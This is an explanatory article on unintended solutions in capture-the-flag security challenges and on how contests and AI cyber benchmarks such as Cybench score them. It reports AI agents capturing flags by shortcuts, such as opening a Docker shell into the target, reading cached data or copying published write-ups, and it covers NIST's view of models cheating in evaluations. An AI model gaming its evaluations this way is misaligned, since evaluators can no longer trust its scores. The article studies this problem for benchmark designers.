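# Unintended solutions in capture-the-flag challenges and how to score them

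## What a captured flag is taken to prove

Capture the flag (CTF) is a type of computer security contest. Organisers build systems with deliberate weaknesses, hide a secret string called a flag behind each weakness, and give points to whoever submits the string. DEF CON, a hacker conference, has hosted a well-known contest since 1996. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) counted 192 online events between January and August 2025 on CTFtime, a website that tracks them.

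AI developers and government institutes now give the same challenges to AI agents, which are models that run commands and use tools over many steps. They use the share of flags an agent captures to measure how well it can hack. The contests and the AI tests are both based on the assumption that a player can get the flag only by using the skill the author wanted to test, but players sometimes get it another way.

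### How the contests work

Most contests use the Jeopardy format, a list of separate challenges that teams can tackle in more or less any order. Each challenge consists of files to download, a remote server to attack, or both. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes the usual categories. In web challenges, the player attacks a website's pages or the database behind them. Cryptography challenges involve an encrypted message or a badly built encryption scheme. In reverse engineering, the player gets a compiled program, usually without its source code, and has to work out what it does in order to extract the flag. In binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", the player has to make a program on a remote server misbehave, for instance by sending it more input than it has room for. Forensics challenges hide the flag in data such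 as a corrupted file or a recording of network traffic.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system, and an exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw.

A flag normally follows a published pattern, often the contest's name followed by text in curly brackets. Players recognise a flag at once, and a program can check it without a human judge. Some challenge authors fill the brackets with random characters, and others use a phrase, often a pun on the solution. Janse van Rensburg and Baker point out that a player who has found half of a phrase can sometimes guess the rest.

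The older format is the attack-and-defence game. In *Ten Years of iCTF*, Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues (2014) describe the one they ran at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Every team receives an identical server running the same flawed programs. Each team has to keep those programs working, repair the flaws, and use what it has learned to break into the other teams' copies. A flag is a piece of data that a team takes from an opponent's machine to show that it got in, and the organisers' software keeps replacing the flags so that each theft counts separately. These games are hard to run, and only 8 of the top 50 contests on CTFtime were of this kind in the paper's count. The AI benchmarks discussed below all use lists of challenges.

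### One flag, two routes

Suppose an author wants to test whether players can carry out an SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to the site's database. She builds a small online bookshop and plants the vulnerability in its search box, where the code pastes whatever the visitor types straight into a database query. She stores the flag, BOOK{read_between_the_lines}, in the same database, in a table that no page of the shop displays.

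The intended solution is the route she has in mind. The player searches for a title with an apostrophe in it, and the shop returns a database error instead of an empty list. The apostrophe has cut the query short, so the database must be reading the player's text as code. The player works out how many columns the query returns, then attaches a second query that lists all the tables. One is called staff_notes, and the player asks for its contents. The shop prints the flag among the search results. The player pastes it into the scoreboard, which compares it with the stored answer and awards the points.

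A second player never uses the search box. While building the shop, the author saved a backup of the database and left it in the folder that holds the site's public pages and pictures. This player tries adding backup.sql to the shop's address, downloads the entire database and searches it for "BOOK{". They submit the same flag as the first player and get the same points.

### The reasoning behind the score

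Set out in full, the case for reading skill off a flag looks like this:

- The flag is secret, so nobody has it who did not get it out of the challenge.
- Only the planted vulnerability leads to the flag.
- Exploiting that vulnerability takes the skill the challenge is meant to test.
- Therefore whoever submits the flag has the skill.

The backup file disproves only the second of these claims, that the planted vulnerability is the only way to get the flag. The flag was still secret when the second player started looking, and SQL injection still takes skill. She may be very good at SQL injection, but her flag is not evidence either way, because she could get it without using that skill.

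An unintended solution is any route that earns the flag, or whatever other success signal the scoring uses, without following the intended solution. This includes the backup file, and also cases where the premise of secrecy fails, such as when someone guesses the flag from its first half or copies it from a write-up (a published explanation of how to solve the challenge).

Organisers have long known that they need to block unintended routes to a flag. In iCTF, each program on a team's server runs under its own user account and can access only its own files. Otherwise, a player who broke into one program could get the flags of all the others, and Vigna and colleagues wanted players to attack a range of programs.

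For some challenges, it is hard to say what counts as an unintended solution. Janse van Rensburg and Baker write that when a challenge consists only of files, organisers expect players to use any means to find the flag inside them. Whether a method is a shortcut depends on what the challenge's author planned. For example, a player might find the flag by running a standard tool that lists all readable text in a program. That may be exactly what the author of a beginners' challenge wanted, but it is a shortcut in a challenge meant to teach careful reverse engineering.

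### Why AI evaluators took up the format

Lee and colleagues call CTF benchmarks the de facto standard for evaluating security agents, and the format suits that purpose. A program checks each answer by comparing two strings, so an evaluator can run hundreds of attempts without a security expert marking any of them. The challenges also come already graded by difficulty. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, sort three widely used collections by level, with InterCode-CTF drawing on a high-school contest, NYU CTF Bench on a university one and Cybench on professional ones.

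Challenges are also plentiful. Zhuo and colleagues took 658 past challenges from an archive that Arizona State University developed for teaching and used software to rebuild them as runnable environments, which took about half a second each. They then kept 486 transcripts in which an agent had captured the flag and trained new models on them. A transcript is the record of an agent's messages, commands and results during one attempt. Some models are therefore now trained on data selected on the assumption that a captured flag shows skill.

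Past challenges come with public write-ups, which is a drawback of reusing them. During a live contest, nobody has published the answer yet. Once the contest is over, an agent may have seen the answer in training or be able to look it up.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the Stanford collection that comes up most often below, contains 40 tasks from four contests held between 2022 and 2024. Seventeen come from a contest by the company HackTheBox, twelve from SekaiCTF, nine from GlacierCTF and two from HKCert, which a Hong Kong government body organises. Sixteen are cryptography tasks, eight web, six reverse engineering, four forensics, two binary exploitation and four miscellaneous. *Cybench* measures difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed during the original contest. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and the researchers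 estimated some of them from announcements in the contests' chat channels.

Each task has a description, some starting files and an automatic check. The agent works in an isolated Linux environment and attacks a separate server over a network. It scores 1 if it submits the right flag, or if the flag merely appears in the output of one of its commands, and 0 otherwise. In a task called MOTP, the target is a login page that asks for a password and then for several one-time codes. The source code given to the agent contains the administrator's password and shows that the site checks the codes with a loose equality test, so the value "true" passes in place of a number. Both flaws are intentional. The files contain a dummy flag, and the real one is only on the server. In another challenge, a leaked password like this one would count as an unplanned route.

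In 2024 the best of eight models solved 17.5% of the tasks without help, and none solved a task that had taken humans more than 11 minutes. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks that the company ran.

Zhang and colleagues saw that a rebuilt task could contain a vulnerability "distinct from the ones that were intended", and inspected the runs by hand for such cases. In one run, an agent found the flag in leftover cached data from Docker, the software that isolates each task's environment. They changed the set-up to clear the cache before each task.

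In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well the reasoning holds up for recent agents. They ran six models on 240 challenges from four collections, including Cybench, and used AI judges to trace 1,056 recovered flags back through the transcripts. In 72.9% of cases, the agent had carried out an attack before recovering the flag. In another 10.9%, no attack was visible, but human reviewers accepted that the agent had worked the flag out by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, and on Cybench that share was 31.0%. Of the unsupported flags, 17 came from memorised or looked-up answers and 151 had been exposed to the agent.

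Milner and colleagues had no reference solutions, so they tested whether the agent had really attacked the target. An agent that broke in through a flaw nobody planned could still be counted in the 72.9%. Security researchers who re-judged a sample without seeing the verdicts agreed with 86.7% of the verdicts that found no demonstrated attack, so some of the unsupported flags may be honest solves. Faulty set-ups may also have pushed up the Cybench number. In one run the agent could not reach the target server and took the flag from a write-up in the contest organisers' public code repository.

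Even so, their Robust CBC case is hard to dismiss. The task's first solve time was 24 hours and 54 minutes, but all six models recovered the flag without carrying out the intended attack, because the flag was exposed. The first solve time measures how hard the cryptography is, so it has no bearing on how hard it is to find an exposed flag.

### Route, rule and scope

An attempt can take an unplanned route, break a stated rule, or attack something out of scope, meaning a system that the player or agent is not authorised to attack. Any of these can happen without the others, but people often confuse the first with the other two.

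Suppose the bookshop's task text reads "Capture the flag on the server named 'shop'. Do not use automated scanning tools." The player who downloads the backup file takes an unplanned route, but she breaks no rule and touches only the server she was free to attack. Another player runs a scanner, which reports the faulty search box, and then performs the planned SQL injection. He has broken a rule, but his flag still shows that he can exploit the flaw, though not that he could have found it unaided. A third player mistypes an address and tries the planned injection on a neighbouring team's copy of the shop. He uses the intended technique and breaks no stated rule, since the task text doesn't mention other machines, but his target is out of scope. Attack-and-defence games always carry this risk. Organisers put the contest on a private network to prevent such accidents, and Janse van Rensburg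 and Baker say players must still take care to hit only in-scope targets.

NIST, the US standards institute, holds that the meaning of a score depends on how the model reached the solution. It takes this position in a 2025 page on AI models cheating in evaluations, written as background to work by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A solution undermines the measurement if it departs from what the evaluator intended, even if the prompt did not forbid it and the model could not have been expected to know better. NIST treats a model's willingness to go against the spirit of its instructions as an important but separate issue.

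Whether a solver broke a rule and whether its flag demonstrates skill are separate questions, as web search shows. Contestants routinely look up techniques and similar cases. Lee and colleagues consider this a normal part of solving and use "cheating" only for relying on an existing write-up instead of solving the challenge. An agent that has a search tool and no instruction against write-ups breaks no stated rule when it opens one, but its flag is not evidence that it has the skill the challenge tests.

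In an early version of Cybench, the target server ran in the same environment as the agent, and one agent used a single Docker command to open a shell inside the server without needing the planted vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues had not planned that route and closed it by isolating the server. The agent was supposed to attack that server, so it stayed in scope. It is less clear whether it broke a rule, because one sentence in the benchmark's published prompt states both that the agent cannot leave its working directory and that it has full access to the host machine.

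## How a challenge comes to have a route its author did not plan

The Cybench researchers learned of their Docker shortcut from an agent that used it, and contest organisers often learn of unintended solutions from players who use them. An author plants one vulnerability, but players also get the system around it, with a web server, an operating system, a program that checks answers, and often a machine shared with other teams. The flag can leak through any of these.

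### A second flaw beside the planted one

Suppose the online bookshop also has a page that displays cover pictures by file name, and the author forgot to restrict which files it opens. A player who requests the database file instead of a picture gets the staff notes and the flag without SQL injection.

In cryptography, the second flaw can be one badly chosen number. CryptoHack, a site that teaches cryptography through puzzles, wrote Forge of Empires for the 2021 contest Cyber Apocalypse. In this challenge, a server gives the flag to anyone who sends a correctly signed message containing "get_flag". The author planted two mistakes. The server does not hash messages (reduce them to a fixed-length fingerprint) before checking the signature, so a player can construct a valid signature for a meaningless message. It also checks the signature against only the last 1,025 bits of the message but looks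 for "get_flag" in the whole message, so the player can put that text in the part the signature does not cover.

CryptoHack (2021) later explained that players could pass the signature check another way. The scheme uses powers of 3, which produce only half of the values they should. Players could therefore choose inputs that reduced the check to 1 = 1 × 1, which is true for any secret key. Ninety-five teams solved the challenge, but CryptoHack does not say how many used each route.

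### Secrets short enough to guess

Some challenges contain a secret that the player is meant to extract through a flaw. For example, a program might load at a memory address that the operating system picks at random. The planned exploit makes the program reveal the address, then uses it to take control. If only 24 bits of the address vary, there are about 16.8 million possibilities, and a player can guess the address instead of making the program reveal it.

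At 1,000 tries a second, guessing takes about 2.3 hours on average, because the player will typically try half of the possibilities. If the program picks a new address for every connection, a failed guess rules nothing out and the average doubles to 4.7 hours. Both times are well within the 24 or 48 hours that rCTF's *Challenge design* gives as the length of a typical online contest.

The developers of rCTF, a contest platform, warn that a challenge open to guessing at 24 bits or fewer rewards players for making many connections rather than for understanding. They suggest limiting connections from each address, lengthening the secret, or requiring a "proof of work", a small computation that the player's machine must finish before each connection. Each extra bit doubles the guessing time, so a 32-bit secret would take about 25 days at the same speed. With one second of computation per connection,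 the 24-bit secret would take 97 days on one processor, though a team that rented a hundred processors would need about a day.

Sometimes the author intends players to guess. In a challenge at SDCTF 2024, players had to request a page by the name "flag", written in a faulty text encoding that gave each letter three or four possible forms. That left between 81 and 256 combinations to try. The contest rules banned brute-forcing, and other organisers reprimanded players for trying the intended solution. The author, sheeptester, issued a clarification about four hours before the end. Some teams still bypassed the intended lesson about encoding by spotting a pattern in the bytes.

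### Checks that confirm one piece at a time

In many reverse engineering challenges, the program asks for the flag and reports whether the answer is right. The author plans for solvers to recover the flag by reversing whatever the program does to hide it.

Suppose the program compares the player's input with the flag one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. The bookshop's flag, BOOK{read_between_the_lines}, has 28 characters. A byte can take 256 values, so a blind search could need 256^28 tries, a number with 68 digits. But the player has the program and can count the instructions it executes for each input. She tries all 256 values for the first byte. Only the right one, "B", raises the count, because the program goes on to the second comparison. She keeps the "B" and finds the second byte the same way.

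She needs at most 256 × 28 = 7,168 tries to find the whole flag, or about seven seconds at 1,000 tries a second. For a flag of n bytes, the check reduces the search from 256^n tries to at most 256 × n. She still doesn't know how the program disguises the flag.

The trick works only if each comparison depends on a single byte of input. If the program hashes the whole input first, a correct first byte makes no visible difference. Timing the check can work as well as counting instructions. rCTF's developers recommend comparing every byte before returning a result.

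### Parameters that standard tools can break

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on a large public number N that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can decrypt the message. Suppose an author picks two primes that are close together and wants players to notice. With N = 3,233, the player rounds the square root of N up to 57 and calculates 57² − 3,233 = 16. Since 16 is 4², the primes are 57 − 4 and 57 + 4, or 53 and 61. The same method works on an enormous N if its primes are close enough.

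If N is only 512 bits long, a player can instead factor it with CADO-NFS, a free program, without noticing anything about the primes. An N of 2,048 bits, a normal length today, is far too large for that program to factor, and the planned method still takes moments. For authors who need small numbers for teaching, rCTF's developers suggest making the flag depend on understanding the structure, so that the raw secret is not enough.

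General-purpose tools can have the same effect. In CryptoHack's Wii Phit, players had a 155-digit number w and the equation 4/w = 1/x + 1/y − 1/z, where x = p + 1,328, y = p + 1,329, z = q − 1, and p and q were the secret primes. The author meant players to recognise the equation as a relative of the Erdős–Straus conjecture, which is about writing 4/w as a sum of three fractions with numerator 1. If w = 2k + 1, then x = k, y = k + 1 and z = k(k + 1)(2k + 1) satisfy the equation, so players only have to halve w and do ordinary arithmetic.

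A few players instead typed the equation into z3, a free program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, and it found the primes. The author had assumed w was too big for this to work. Thirty-eight teams solved the challenge.

### Files and settings that give the flag away

The bookshop's forgotten backup is the simplest case. In October 2025, Intigriti, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, set a monthly challenge with the flag in a file with a long random name in the server's top folder. Such a name protects a file only while nobody can list its folder. One player, klefz, took control of the server, listed the folder and read the file. klefz also found an unintended solution. The server's download tool, cURL, accepted addresses that pointed to the server's own disk, and one such request listed the same folder.

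Cloud settings can expose the flags of more than one challenge. Organisers often rent servers from Amazon or Google, where a machine can request temporary login credentials from a fixed internal address. Unless the organisers block that address, a player who can make a challenge server send requests can also request the credentials. If the account those credentials belong to has broad permissions, the player may be able to reach other challenges. rCTF's developers advise organisers to assume that players can run commands inside every challenge, even if the planned solution doesn't require it.

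An author can also hide the flag well but leave readable text that leads players to it. For another SDCTF challenge, sheeptester put the flag checker in the code that a visitor's browser downloads and disguised the text "sdctf" so that nobody could search for it. But he left the word "flag" readable in the checker's messages. Searching for that word led to the right line, and players could copy the nearby code and run it to print the flag. With 106 solves, it became one of the easiest challenges in the contest.

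An unintended solution can still be difficult. Only two teams solved "variants", a reverse engineering challenge at GPN CTF 2025. *GPN CTF 2025* (lunbun, 2025) describes an unintended solution to it that starts from a mangled copy of the flag inside the program file, which the player still had to work out how to restore.

### Servers that players share

When all teams attack the same server, a solver who takes control of it can change what the next player finds. Suppose a binary exploitation challenge runs as one long-lived program. The first solver breaks in and replaces the program with a version that prints the flag to anyone who connects. The second player then gets the flag just by connecting. The first solver could also delete the flag or crash the program for everyone.

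The organisers of corCTF 2022 dropped a web challenge for the second reason, after they realised that players could make it unsolvable for other teams (strlc, 2022, *corCTF 2022 Challenges*).

The usual remedy is to give every connection its own process. Genovese (2017), who had helped run the DEF CON contest, recommended this in *What I've Learned Writing CTF Challenges* but acknowledged that it is not always feasible. Web challenges can be hard to isolate this way because the planned attack may depend on something shared, such as a malicious script that the player stores on the site for another visitor to load.

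### What players did in four contests

Love Notes, a web challenge at CrewCTF 2025, was a note-taking site with a bot, an automated browser that acts as the victim. The flag was in the bot's own notes, and the bot opened any note that a player reported. The site's pages had a security header meant to stop browsers from running scripts that players had injected.

The planned route used a style sheet to get around the header. The player would write rules that loaded a font from the player's own server only if a link on the bot's page began with a certain character. Each font request would confirm one more character of the address of the bot's note. The address had 32 unknown characters with 16 possible values each, so 512 rules would cover it.

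albertofdr (2025) explains in *CrewCTF 2025* that shortly before the contest he rewrote his challenge's code for returning a single note. The site's software had been adding the security header automatically, but his hand-written version, full of joke headers, left it out. Most teams reported using a note that redirected the bot to a second note, where a script could run freely and fetch everything the bot had written. He woke up to a high number of solves, and somebody published a write-up before the contest ended. He fixed the flaw with one line and released the repaired challenge as Hate Notes, a revenge challenge (a repaired version released during the same contest). He does not say how many teams used each route.

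SpongeBob SquarePants, another CryptoHack challenge, required players to find a collision, meaning two different messages with the same hash. The hash function kept an internal state of 18 bytes and mixed each message block into 8 of them, which left 10 bytes, or 80 bits, that a player could not set directly. Finding two messages that agree on 80 bits takes around 2^40 attempts, too many for most players.

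The author had planted a weakness that kept three bits of every byte at zero if the player chose suitable messages. Only 50 bits then had to agree, so about 2^25 (34 million) attempts were enough.

The second CryptoHack (2021) post describes a much shorter route. The state starts as all zeros, and each round of the function moves bits between bytes and then replaces each byte using a fixed table. When all 18 bytes are equal, moving bits between them changes nothing, so only the table has an effect, and applying it to zero 12 times gives zero again. Each message block takes eight rounds, so three blocks of zeros take 24 rounds and return the state to all zeros. A message of 24 zero bytes therefore has the same hash as an empty message. One player told CryptoHack that he had been trying random things and got lucky.

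Sixty-one teams solved it, while the three other challenges that CryptoHack rated "Insane" had 18 to 20 solves each. That gap suggests that most teams took the short route, although the four challenges differ and nobody counted how many teams took each route. Organisers can't rely on such a gap to reveal an unintended solution. Forge of Empires, for example, had 95 solves, well within the range of 75 to 334 for CryptoHack's other medium challenges.

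More teams solved CTFinder, a web challenge at idekCTF 2025, than its author expected. The author checked most of the solvers individually and, as of the last check, had found none who used the planned route (jun0911, 2025, *2025 idekctf CTFinder Writeup*).

Players don't always find the easier way in. hxp, which organised hxp CTF 2021, reported that everyone who solved its challenge "counter" seemed to have taken the hard way, which exploited temporary files created by the web server. hxp then published the easier solution itself. This is not a clear case of an unintended solution, because hxp evidently knew about the weakness. In *The end of PHP LFI challenges (?)*, it thanks three teams for "also discovering" it.

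### Why the author's own test misses these routes

Authors normally test a challenge by solving it. Genovese recommended a one-line command that runs the exploit and prints the flag, so that anyone on the team can check that the challenge still works. Such a test can show that the planned route works, but not that it is the only one. In Hate Notes, the planned route worked with albertofdr's rewritten code plus the one missing header. A script that followed it would probably have succeeded on the faulty Love Notes too, and the organisers would have seen nothing wrong.

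The author also knows too much to play the challenge as a stranger would. sheeptester admits that he never tried to retrieve the flag from his browser challenge before releasing it. He only pasted in the right answer to confirm that the checker accepted it. A tester who had to find the flag might well have started by searching for the word "flag".

Independent testers help, but they can also miss unintended solutions. One of CryptoHack's testers tried z3 on Wii Phit, and the program hung. He had left out the condition that p and q must be positive, and with that condition added, z3 finds the primes. CryptoHack spent about a month writing and testing its 17 challenges and still documented unintended solutions to three of them.

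One reason shortcuts survive testing is that far more people play a challenge than test it. If one team in a hundred would spot a shortcut, two independent testers would both miss it 98 times out of 100, but about 47 of the 4,740 teams at Cyber Apocalypse would find it. Players also have a stronger reason to look, because they are racing for flags and will take a shortcut if the rules allow it. Venax (2025), in advice to new authors on the site of picoCTF, a contest for beginners, warns that a player may get through a planned ten-step path with a ten-line script.

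### What organisers advise

Venax's main recommendation is to have other experienced players solve the challenge before the contest. rCTF's checklist includes having two testers per challenge and checking that the flag is correct and in the expected format.

To keep players from interfering with each other, rCTF's developers recommend a separate sandbox for each connection, with no network access, a file system that players can't write to, and limits on time and memory. The platform can also start a separate copy of a challenge for every team.

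Software versions also need to stay the same between testing and the contest. Authors usually build a challenge on a standard container image such as "ubuntu:22.04", but its maintainers can move that name to a newer build. If the organisers rebuild the challenge the week before the contest, they may get a different version of a system library. The planned exploit may then fail, and the testers' findings may no longer apply to the system that players will attack. Authors can avoid this by specifying the exact build by its fingerprint.

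rCTF's developers also tell organisers to refuse substantial changes in the final days. That might not have saved Love Notes, since albertofdr's rewrite was only a few lines long and could easily have passed as a small fix.

Stating the flag format matters because players use it as information. In PhaseStream, CryptoHack's easiest cipher challenge, the author scrambled the flag with a repeating five-character key. Every flag in the contest began with the five characters "CHTB{", so players could combine them with the start of the scrambled text to recover the key, "mykey". The author intended this solution, but the same knowledge could open an unplanned route in a challenge whose author hadn't considered it. If a solution relies on the format, rCTF's developers want the author to write the format into the source code as an explicit check. They recommend adding the same check to every cryptography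 and reverse engineering challenge, so that its presence isn't a hint.

None of this guarantees a single route. jun0911 had suspected the weak points in CTFinder beforehand but left them in, because fixing them all would have made the challenge messy, and the repaired code still seemed to have parts that players could get around. hxp's "includer's revenge" was one line of code that displayed or ran whatever file the visitor named. The organisers had adjusted the server's settings to block the known solutions. Their write-up shows how to attack the half of the line that displays files, and the three teams they thanked had got in through the web server's temporary files. After the contest, loknop's *Solving "includer's revenge" from hxp ctf 2021 without controlling any files* described another route, which didn't require the player to control any file on the server.

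## How competitions score solutions the author did not plan

Organisers usually learn of an unintended solution while the contest is running. Genovese (2016), in *Capture the Flag*, calculated that 1,000 teams do ten hours of a lone tester's work in 36 seconds. By the time the bookshop challenge's author hears about the backup file, several teams will probably have submitted the flag. She and the other organisers then have to decide how many points those teams should get.

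### How a shortcut changes the points

Many contest platforms lower a challenge's value each time another team solves it, so the number of solves sets the price instead of the author's guess at the difficulty. CTFd's *Dynamic Value*, a documentation page for one such platform, has this formula:

value = ((minimum − initial) ÷ decay²) × solves² + initial

"Decay" is the number of solves at which the challenge reaches its minimum value. The platform rounds the value up and never lets it fall below the minimum. Every team that has solved the challenge gets its current value, so when a new solve lowers that value, earlier solvers lose points too.

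Suppose the bookshop starts at 500 points with a minimum of 100 and a decay of 20. The fraction is −400 ÷ 400 = −1, so the value is 500 minus the square of the number of solves. Three teams carry out the SQL injection, and each gets 491 points. Then twelve teams download the backup file. With 15 solves, the challenge is worth 500 − 225 = 275 points to every team that solved it. The three injection teams each lose 216 points, although the injection was no easier than before. At 20 solves, the challenge would be worth only 100 points.

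The formula limits how many points teams get from the shortcut. With a fixed value of 500, the twelve teams that used the backup would have gained 500 points each instead of 275. The falling value is a fair estimate of how easy the flag was to get, but it is too low for the three teams that took the harder route.

An unintended solve affects scores differently under other formulas. rCTF's *Scoring providers* lists one that gives a challenge full value for up to two solves and no value once there is a third. If two teams had solved it by injection, a third team with the backup file could reduce their points to zero. Another formula gives a challenge more points the later its first solve comes. If one team found the backup in the first hour, the challenge would stay worth few points even if no other team ever found it.

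Adjusting a challenge's point value by hand does not separate intended from unintended solutions. On rCTF, changing a challenge's minimum or maximum points immediately recalculates the score of everyone who has already solved it, whichever route they took.

### Leave it, repair it, reissue it or withdraw it

The table shows how many points the bookshop teams would have after each of the organisers' four main options, assuming that no other team solves the original challenge and that only the three injection teams solve the revenge challenge.

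| Organisers' decision | Each injection team | Each backup team |
|---|---|---|
| Let the points stand | 275 | 275 |
| Repair the challenge and keep the solves | 275 | 275 |
| Release a revenge challenge | 275 + 491 = 766 | 275 |
| Withdraw the challenge | 0 | 0 |

If the organisers let the points stand, the injection teams go on losing points for as long as other teams keep finding the file.

Repairing the challenge stops that slide but puts later teams at some disadvantage. The sixteenth team to solve it has to do the injection and gets 244 points, the same as a team that downloaded a file that morning. Players may also take the announcement of a repair as a hint that there was an easier way in. Organisers of the DEF CON contest have long refused to give hints once anybody has solved a challenge. The Order of the Overflow, which ran the contest in 2020, explains why in its *DC 28 CTF Postmortem*.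 A hint is unfair to the teams that solved the challenge without it, because they might have finished sooner with it and had more time for other challenges.

A repair can also break something else. During the 2020 final, one service's author was looking into whether to restore an extra route that the organisers had accidentally broken in the service, called bdooos. While doing so, he merged in a newer version of the organisers' challenge template, which changed a setting that controlled where the game placed its flags. Teams then broke into the service and got expired flags. The organisers misread the complaints for a little over an hour because the service also exposed old flags by design.

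A revenge challenge restores the difference between the two groups, as albertofdr's Hate Notes was meant to do for Love Notes. However, it can give the injection teams too many points. If their exploit still works on the repaired version, they earn 491 more points for running it again and end up 275 points ahead of a team that solved an equally hard challenge with no leak.

Withdrawing the challenge takes the same number of points from everyone who solved it, but the injection teams lose more work. Teams still trying to solve it also lose the time they spent. In one contest, a member of the Order of the Overflow worked on two challenges that the organisers never scored because of their own mistakes. The group calls this upsetting but fair, since nobody had singled out a team.

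Coldwind, who has played in these contests for close to 20 years, writes that if somebody posts a flag publicly, the organisers can replace it. If somebody posts a working exploit, he thinks they can only invalidate the challenge, though he had never seen that happen.

Organisers could delete all 15 solves, repair the shop and make everyone solve it again. The injection teams would return to 491 points and the backup teams would have none. This would come closest to scoring the intended skill, but it would take points from teams that had broken no rule. Organisers also tend not to correct scores after their own mistakes. At an earlier DEF CON final, a team called DEFKOR00T exploited a service for about 45 minutes and received only flags full of zeros. The organisers fixed the fault but didn't award the missing flags.

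### What the repaired source gives away

Players often receive a challenge's source code, and a revenge challenge comes with a corrected copy. A player with both copies can use a standard tool to list the differences. In the bookshop, the only difference would be the deleted file backup.sql. If the original shop is still online, any team can now download the file there and collect the points.

The comparison also helps players solve the revenge challenge. albertofdr fixed Love Notes by adding one missing security header. A player who saw that change would know that the easy route had depended on the header's absence and that the planned route had to work with the header in place, and so could skip many approaches that would fail.

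rCTF's *Challenges* warns about this because it devalues the work of teams that found the original solution themselves. It recommends putting the new source in an encrypted archive with the original challenge's flag as the password, so that only teams that have solved the original can open it. The choice of encryption method matters because common tools can get past ZipCrypt, an old method for protecting zip files, without the password.

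This protects the earlier solvers but disadvantages everyone else. A team that never solved the original has to attack the revenge challenge without its source or go back and solve the original first. In the bookshop, the quickest way to solve the original would be to find the backup file.

### Where tolerance ends

Organizers generally let players use any flaw they find inside a challenge, but they are much less tolerant of attacks on things other teams depend on, such as the scoreboard, the servers or another team's copy of a challenge.

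Coldwind recalls that when a team broke into the scoreboard, organisers once often saw it as within the spirit of the game. They removed the points the team had given itself, then awarded bonus points for finding the vulnerability. He warns that he is working from memory and that some of his stories are second-hand.

Some scoreboard attacks don't require breaking into the system. Coldwind describes a system that checked whether a team had already submitted a flag, then awarded the points, and then recorded the submission. A team that sent the same flag over several connections at once could pass the check on each one before the system recorded any of them. If four connections got through with a 275-point flag, the team would collect 1,100 points. Organisers can prevent this by processing submissions one at a time.

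The team LC↯BC reached the 2016 final of CODEGATE, a contest in Seoul with $55,000 in prizes. In *CODEGATEgate*, the team writes that it used a publicly known flaw in an old version of Linux to take full control of a game server, then found that every game server had an administrator account with the same password. The players say they accessed all of these machines and the scoreboard servers, and could have submitted every flag in the contest. They took one flag early but did not submit it until they had solved the challenge properly.

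LC↯BC won on points, but the organisers disqualified it for using remote help rather than for the break-in. Ten minutes before the end, the team submitted a flag that a teammate in Russia had obtained. The organisers asked to see the exploit, but the teammate was asleep. After the contest, the organisers asked the ten teams to vote on whether remote help was acceptable. Seven voted against it, and LC↯BC lost first place. The rules on the contest's own screens did not mention remote help, although a reader pointed out that a page on CODEGATE's website limited finalists to four players. This account does not include the organisers' side, so it is unclear whether they knew about the break-in to the servers. Some readers thought that the break-in alone justified disqualification.

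In attack-and-defence games, a team can gain an advantage by stealing a flag and then deleting it so that no other team can steal it. The organisers of rwthCTF 2013 dealt with this by awarding points for a theft only if the game's server could still collect the flag from the victim's machine afterwards, so a team that broke the service also lost the points (oldeurope, *Scoring in rwthCTF 2013*, 2013). In the 2020 DEF CON final, the organisers treated deliberately crashing another team's service as a breach of policy, but allowed for accidents by players testing their attacks.

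Organisers can also make mistakes when they enforce rules. In the same final, another team accused Tea Deliverers of disguising the code of a repaired program, which the challenge forbade. After a quick look, the organisers agreed and cut the team off for about six minutes, roughly one scoring round. They later learned that the team had only compressed the file with a common tool, which the organisers had meanwhile decided to allow. They apologised to the team.

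Some cases are harder to judge, such as when players who get into a shared server look through its temporary folder for exploits that other teams left behind. Coldwind says this can halve the time a solution takes, and he isn't convinced that it is abuse. He would rather organisers separate the teams so that the question doesn't come up.

StalkR, a reader of his post, suggested that organisers include a challenge with no solution. If a team submits that challenge's flag, the organisers know that the team has broken into the infrastructure.

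### A contest that paid for flaws nobody planted

In an ordinary CTF, an unplanned flaw earns points only if it leads to the flag. DARPA, the US defence research agency, went further in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched open-source software for vulnerabilities and repaired them without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the final, which ran for about 143 hours and included 53 challenges. The organisers had planted vulnerabilities in real programs, but those programs also had flaws of their own, including some zero-days, which the software's maintainers didn't yet know about.

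DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) let unplanned vulnerabilities score under the same test as planted ones. The contest had no flags. Each challenge came with one or more harnesses, small programs that feed input to the software, and a system proved a vulnerability by submitting an input that reliably crashed the software through a harness. After the round, the organisers grouped the crashing inputs from all teams with their own and counted each group that came from the same underlying flaw as one vulnerability, rather than working from a fixed list of right answers.

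A proof earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, and both values fell by half over the time allowed. A system could also earn points by correctly linking a proof to its patch. Suppose a system found a zero-day, patched it and linked the proof to the patch halfway through the time allowed. The proof and patch would each earn 75% of their full value, or 1.5 and 4.5 points, and the link would earn half their sum, or 3 points. A planted flaw would have earned the same total of 9 points.

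Zhang, Park and colleagues found that eight of the challenges had no planted vulnerability and served only as places to look for zero-days. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reported that the finalists found 54 of 70 known vulnerabilities and 18 real ones that the organisers had not planted. About a quarter of the distinct flaws they found would have scored nothing under a rule that counted only planted ones. One finalist, FuzzingBrain, claims that six of its 28 finds were zero-days.

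Under this rule, a serious flaw earned nothing if no harness could reach it. In most of the challenges, systems had to examine a recent change to a program and scored only for flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. A zero-day that could already crash the program before the change earned no points.

DARPA was much stricter about shortcuts around the software. It acknowledged in its guide that the organisers "cannot rule out loopholes in the design or implementation" of the scoring, and warned teams not to exploit them without addressing vulnerabilities. Tampering with the contest's infrastructure meant disqualification. Teams also could not compare a challenge with the public version of the same program, because the differences would show where the organisers had planted flaws. rCTF's developers use encryption to prevent this kind of comparison.

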